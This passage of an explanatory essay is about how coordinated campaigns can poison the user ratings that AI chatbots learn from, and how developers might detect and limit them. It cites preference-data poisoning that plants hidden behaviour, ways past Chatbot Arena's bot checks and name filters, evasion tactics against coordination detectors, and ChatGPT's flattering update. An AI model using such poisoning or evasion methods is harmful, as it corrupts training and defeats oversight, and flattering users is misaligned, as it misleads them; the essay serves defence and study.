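Without further assumptions, any method that prevents this completely (a strategyproof method) may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction among *k* raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone dissatisfied.

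Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the behaviour with the best result under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each rater, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

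gain from misreporting ≤ κ × √(d/n)

loss of total satisfaction ≤ √(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n)

The factors κ and κ* are larger when a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater would halve the possible gain from misreporting. But doubling the number of raters doubles the last term, unless each rater also supplies four times as many comparisons. Even if all the raters want the same thing, the guarantee contains the extra factor of k.

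The method may suit a few dozen paid annotators better than millions of users who each press a button once or twice. It also assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Its guarantee applies to one rater who misreports while everyone else's data stays the same. An operator with 40 accounts counts as 40 raters, so the guarantee doesn't cover that operator's combined gain.

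Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee or use payments. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by misreporting but doesn't entirely remove the incentive. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a scheme in which people pay for the cost their reports impose on others. ChatGPT seems unlikely to charge people for a thumbs-down, and a government could probably afford the fee if it did.

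### What votes can't reveal

Suppose 35 people prefer an answer that begins with an army's statement, and 15 prefer one that begins with residents' testimony. The second answer then gets 21 more votes. They might come from 21 displaced residents who found one another on Telegram, or from one operator with 21 accounts. If the votes are identical, any method that uses only the votes, whether a mean, a median or a reward model, must give the same result in both cases, so it can't count the residents' votes and ignore the operator's.

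More detailed votes don't remove this limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, rather than comparisons between two. Such rankings might help a developer distinguish people with different tastes, but the operator can submit the same rankings as the residents. Bridging-based rating also considers how each account voted in the past, but a patient operator can imitate that history. A strategyproof rule doesn't help either, because the operator may be reporting a real preference 21 times.

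A platform needs information from outside the votes to treat the two groups differently, such as whether one person controls all the accounts. Even that information may not be enough, because an organiser could pay 21 real residents to vote for the answer they would have chosen anyway.

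## Defences for systems that learn from users

To tell 21 residents from one operator with 21 accounts, a developer can look at records such as when each account opened and what else it has done. Most methods for using these records come from research on spam, recommender systems and propaganda accounts. Researchers seem to have tried only some of these methods on preference data, meaning people's comparisons or ratings of AI answers.

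| Defence | Public tests on preference data | Closest other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account age and proof of use | None | Spam filters and shopping reviews |
| Logins, bot checks and rate limits | Votes on a chatbot leaderboard | Spam filters |
| Detecting coordinated groups | None | Known campaigns on social media |
| Weighting people by reliability | Inconsistent raters, not organised ones | Community Notes |
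| Training that tolerates false labels | Noisy or flipped labels | — |
| Limiting a group's influence | None | Classifiers trained with differential privacy |
| Holding back crisis data | None | Review freezes |
| Comparison with a clean model | Laboratory poisoning | — |
| Rollback | ChatGPT's flattering update, which was not an attack | — |

### When a rating arrives

A developer can give less weight to new accounts. This limits an operator who opens a thousand accounts on the first day of a war, but not one who bought or prepared them earlier, as somebody seems to have done with the 575,000 dormant accounts in Pakistan. Meta found a Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election that had set up some of its Pages months in advance and filled them with legitimate news. The operators renamed the Pages simultaneously just before the campaign. Sudden, simultaneous changes to several old accounts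 may be a better warning sign than account age.

Proof of use helps a shop more than a chatbot company. A shop can check whether a reviewer bought the product, but anyone who rates a chatbot's answer, including the simulated attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, has used the chatbot. Controlling when people can rate may help more. X already invites randomly chosen contributors to rate some notes. A chatbot company could likewise ask users to compare answers in one conversation out of a hundred, and give those comparisons more weight than volunteered ratings. A campaign would then need about a hundred times as many conversations to get the same number of ratings, although it could still choose the subject of those conversations.

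Bot checks stop attackers who make little effort to evade them. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers sent 100 automated queries to Chatbot Arena on 13 October 2024 and got past both of its bot-detection services. Arena also discards votes if an answer reveals the model's name, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that an attacker could ask for the name in an encoded form.

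Caps on each person's ratings are harder to get around, but doing so still costs little. If a developer counted at most five ratings per person on one subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 false ratings. At about $3 per phone plan, the price in the Community Notes study, those accounts would cost about $120. But the attacker would have to make all 40 behave alike, which gives the developer a pattern to look for before training.

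### Finding groups that act alike

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, look for accounts whose timing matches more closely than chance would explain. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a separate network for each kind of action, such as sharing a link or reposting a post. Connect two accounts if both have acted on the same item.
2. For each shared item, measure the average time between one account's action and the other's next action.
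3. Redraw the times at random 100 times. If *r* of the random gaps are as short as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/101. A small p-value means that chance rarely produces such a close match.
4. Combine the p-values for all the items a pair shares into one value, *p*, and give the pair a score of −log p − 1. Independent accounts should average zero.
5. Put the scores in a grid with a row and a column for each account. A coordinated group forms a block of high scores, and a standard calculation (the grid's leading eigenvector) picks out the accounts most likely to belong to it.

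Suppose two accounts have shared the same three links, and for each link only one of the 100 random gaps was as short as the real one. Each link then has a p-value of about 0.02. Combining the three gives a p-value of about 0.0006 and a score of 6.4.

Keeping the networks separate matters because combining them can hide a campaign. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that accounts could like or follow at random to look less similar while still pushing the same hashtags.

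The third step requires deciding what counts as chance, because people can act at the same time without coordinating. Many post in the evening, and thousands of strangers may all share a video within minutes of an explosion. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tested four definitions of chance on 26 known influence operations. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that were flagged. A perfect method scores 1.

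| What the random times preserve | Networks where detection should be easy | Median F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the overall period of activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's daily and weekly rhythm | 54% | 0.24 |
| How quickly each item spread | 36% | 0.18 |

The last definition suits a crisis best because it doesn't treat a shared reaction to news as suspicious, but it is also the worst at identifying campaigns. Much of a campaign's activity consists of quick reactions to the same items, so correcting for quick reactions hides the campaign too.

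Even in the networks where detection should have been easy, the method typically found only 34% to 38% of an operation's members. When the researchers pooled all kinds of action, typically 78% to 96% of the accounts it flagged were ordinary. They had also given the method the number of members to look for, which a platform wouldn't know. Nearly every network contained a group more tightly connected than chance would predict, whether or not that group was the operation, so a dense cluster doesn't prove there is a campaign.

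Small groups are especially hard to find. For *k* coordinated accounts among *n*, the fast tests in the study detect a group if the average score of its pairs exceeds the smaller of

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 200 needs an average score of about 0.36 for the method to detect it, and a group of 40 needs about 2.6. If the 40 average less than about 0.5, no test can reliably detect them, however much computing power the developer has. The 26 operations averaged 2.6 when the method allowed only for each account's active period, and 0.7 when it allowed for daily rhythms. The formulas assume that every pair of accounts shares at least one item, so they are only a rough guide to real data.

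Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, got better results by training a classifier on accounts that Twitter had already tied to state operations. They connected accounts that posted the same links, hashtags or similar text, reposted the same posts, or quickly reposted the same people. In a test that combined operations from several countries, 95% of the accounts the classifier flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 70% of all the operations' accounts.

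But members of the operations made up about 6% of the accounts in Luceri and colleagues' dataset, compared with much less than 1% in the four topics studied by Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*. The figures from Luceri and colleagues imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of ordinary accounts. If 1,000 out of a million accounts belonged to an operation, a classifier with the same error rates would find 700 of them and wrongly flag about 2,200 others, so about three quarters of the accounts it flagged would be innocent.

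A stricter threshold reduces this problem but misses most campaigners. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) reports a method that was right about more than 90% of the accounts it flagged but found only about a tenth of the accounts it should have flagged. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a similarly cautious choice to avoid accusing legitimate users. A developer who only leaves ratings out of a training set can reasonably accept more false positives than a platform that closes accounts.

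Chatbot ratings would also need a different kind of network. Thousands of people can repost one post, but chatbot users rarely rate the same answer because the chatbot writes a new one each time. A developer could group the prompts by subject and look for accounts that rate the same subjects in the same direction at similar times. If the subjects were too broad, this would link many strangers who merely support the same side.

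### Campaigns written by AI

In August 2026 Meta judged that behavioural detection still worked against AI-assisted influence operations. It found the networks described in its report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even if AI writes every post. Meta had not yet seen extensive use of AI agents that plan and adapt by themselves, and it called the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite".

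Meta based this judgment on networks it had caught. A better test would include campaigns that a detector might miss. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) built such a test in *TeleTwin*, using more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They inserted groups of 5 to 20 invented channels into the data, without posting anything to Telegram. A language model wrote these channels' posts, most of which were ordinary news meant to disguise the campaign.

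The table gives the chance that each detector rated a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Careless campaign | More careful campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied posts | 0.36–0.53 when AI reworded them |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when spread over six hours |
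| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day |

A detector that looked for shared links also became useless once the campaign left them out. These changes take an operator almost no effort. The meaning detector did much better, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But for campaigns with one post a day, typically at most one of the detector's ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

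This is good evidence against relying on public text and timing, but it doesn't directly contradict Meta, which can also examine data such as the devices and internet addresses behind its accounts. Chatbot companies have some of the same data, if they keep it. A campaign can make that data less useful by spreading its work over several companies' services, and Meta has found that threat actors who switch between AI models are harder for any one developer to recognise.

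*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues from simulations that coordinated AI agents are fundamentally difficult to detect. But simulations may exaggerate the difficulty. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced real Telegram channels with AI agents, every detector failed, largely because the simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) agrees with Meta that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

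### Limiting influence during training

A developer who can't identify a campaign can still make training less sensitive to it. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.5% false preference data was enough to plant harmful hidden behaviour, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model despite conventional defences. Most research on robust training assumes that labelling errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes this gap for training on stored preferences and proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of deliberately flipped labels.

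Another approach is to trust people according to how reliable they have been. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use software that guesses which answer is better in each comparison, estimates how often each rater agrees with those guesses, and then improves the guesses by giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats this until the estimates settle. Each comparison then counts in training with

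weight = ½ × [1 + tanh(s/λ)]

Here s is 1 if the raters all agree and 0 if they are evenly divided after weighting for reliability. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ increases, and λ sets how quickly. With λ at 0.5, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.98, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.53. No comparison has a weight below 0.5, so this step can reduce a rating's influence by at most half.

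Judging raters' reliability by how often they agree works against careless raters, because their mistakes differ. Campaigners agree with one another, so if they supply three of the five judgments in every comparison about a town, the software will probably rate them as reliable and the residents as unreliable. Community Notes' filter for unreliable raters fails in much the same way once dishonest raters can change the outcomes.

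*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring reliability by whether people give the same answer when asked again later, or when the wording or order of the options changes. This avoids comparing people with a majority that may be false, but an operator following a script can pass the test by answering consistently. Both proposals also need several judgments from each person, and most chatbot users rate very few answers.

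Limiting the influence of a suspicious group would be more direct. In the earlier example, 35 honest votes for answer A and 15 for answer B became a tie when 20 coordinated votes arrived for B. If the developer let the suspected group supply at most a tenth of the total weight, those 20 votes would count as about 5.6, and A would still win by 35 to 20.6. If the 20 turn out to be real residents, they will have lost most of their influence, whereas deletion would have removed all of it. The cap works only if the developer identifies the group correctly. Differential privacy doesn't require identifying a group, but it limits everyone's influence, including that of people with useful corrections.

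A developer could also set aside ratings about a war for a few weeks and train on everything else. Once the facts were clearer, reviewers could check a random sample before releasing the rest for training. If 12 of 200 upvoted answers turned out to be false, the estimated error rate would be 6%, give or take about three percentage points. The developer could compare this rate with the rate for ordinary subjects. The check would work less well for answers that are true but one-sided, because reviewers would have to agree on what was missing.

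### Comparing models and going back

The clearest way to measure the effect of suspicious ratings is to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned from those ratings. Random choices during training also change a model, so the developer would have to train several copies of each version. This is probably affordable for a small reward model but expensive for a leading chatbot, so the developer might compare reward models first and retrain the chatbot only if the two versions gave different scores.

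Ordinary benchmarks can miss changes caused by manipulated feedback, as one did in *LLM Hypnosis*, so the developer needs to test the model with questions about the campaign's subject, in every important language and worded as ordinary users would ask them. Some of these questions, such as who controlled a town on a certain date, have factual answers. For others, such as which name to use for the town, the developer can measure whether the model's usual answers have changed, without deciding which side is right.

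Detecting a small change requires many answers. Suppose the version trained without the ratings uses one side's name for the town in 50% of its answers, and the version trained with them uses it in 58%. With 100 independent answers from each version, this gap could easily be due to chance. With 500 from each, it would be about two and a half times the standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. Repeating one question 500 times would be less informative, because the answers would be too similar.

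If the tests find damage, the developer can restore the previous model, as OpenAI did after the flattery problem. But if somebody discovers a political slant six months later, restoring the old model would also undo six months of improvements. The developer may instead have to retrain from a saved copy, leaving out the suspect ratings. That requires a record of the ratings used to train each version.

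Restoring the chatbot doesn't repair the reward model. If the reward model learned to favour the campaign's answers, the next round of training will teach the chatbot that preference again. So will training on any answers the developer saved from the damaged chatbot.

### People who look like a campaign

People under attack may all report the same video within minutes. Members of a diaspora may follow the same few Telegram channels and share the same links when news arrives from home. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that shared identities and strong emotions often align people's behaviour without deliberate strategy. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, about one in ten forwards occurred within roughly two minutes of the original post.

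The test also measured which real channels the detectors wrongly flagged. With the threshold set low enough to catch 80% of a quiet campaign, the meaning detector flagged 17% of ordinary channels, including 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the Iran–Israel war, a detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The percentages are rough because the groups are small, but a detector can evidently be unfair to either side, depending on how it works.

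Channels that repeated the same agencies or official statements were most at risk of being mistaken for members of a campaign. In the Telegram simulation, some ordinary channels also began repeating the campaign's claims after seeing them, and detectors flagged several of these as members. Excluding everyone who looks coordinated from a model's training data could therefore remove the views of people a campaign has persuaded and of communities with few independent sources.

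Checks made when feedback is collected can exclude genuine users. A refugee with a new phone may have a new account, and a hundred people in a shelter may share one internet connection. A strict minimum account age or a limit per connection would exclude them, while a manipulator with old accounts and a hundred phone plans would pass.

Users will never know that a developer has discarded their feedback, so they can't appeal as they might if a post disappeared. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) recommends that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and provide a way to deal with false positives. In 2025, Meta changed its policy to help genuine communities stay online if an influence operation had targeted or taken over their groups without their involvement. Nothing similar seems to exist for people whose feedback a developer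 excludes from training. At a minimum, developers could measure how much feedback their filters remove from each language and region.

Delay does the most harm in systems that learn or react quickly. If X held each like for a day to check it, a new author's post would miss its two-hour chance to reach strangers. Delay does less harm in chatbots, because a user's correction that enters training next month is already too late to warn anyone that a bridge closed this morning. A developer could pass such corrections to the people who maintain its search tool, who would still have to verify them.

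Some corrections stay useful for longer, such as those from residents who notice that a chatbot confuses two villages with similar names or gives the wrong instructions for an air-raid alert. Holding back their ratings could leave the mistake in place until the next version. It therefore makes sense to hold back ratings only on the affected subjects, and to have someone read the written corrections first.

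### What regulators require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The assessment has to cover recommenders, other relevant algorithms, and deliberate manipulation of the service, including through fake accounts. Coordinated likes and complaints fall within its scope. Because freedom of expression is one of the protected rights, a platform also has to consider whether its filters silence people.

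Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must issue a warning and then temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Platforms must also give reasons when they remove or demote someone's content, and most must let that person challenge the decision. In a serious crisis, the European Commission can require the largest services to assess and reduce their contribution to the threat.

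Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from these services to study such risks. In principle, they could ask for the records needed to measure how coordinated likes changed a post's reach. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it might well do so if researchers request the data behind its spam filters.

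The act doesn't mention ratings of AI answers. If a chatbot is part of a large platform, as Meta AI is on Instagram and Grok is on X, regulators have a good argument that the platform's risk assessment should cover how the chatbot learns from users. A standalone chatbot has these duties only if it legally counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it as a very large one.

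Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The official template requires them to state whether they trained on users' interactions, but not how much weight they gave to ratings or how they checked for organised campaigns. The act explicitly requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to be protected against data poisoning, but ordinary chatbots aren't usually classed as high-risk. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include organised manipulation of the models' training, but the act doesn't specifically require them to look for coordinated ratings.

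American rules mostly target the trade in fake engagement. A 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans businesses from knowingly buying or selling fake reviews, as well as fake followers or views that misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes. The rule gives little protection against a government that buys engagement for political reasons, or volunteers who provide it for free.

European privacy law can make detection harder because it bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. As a compromise, a developer could check for coordination before deleting the link between a rating and its account, then store only the result and a random group number with each rating. The developer could then remove a suspicious group from the next training run without keeping its members' names.
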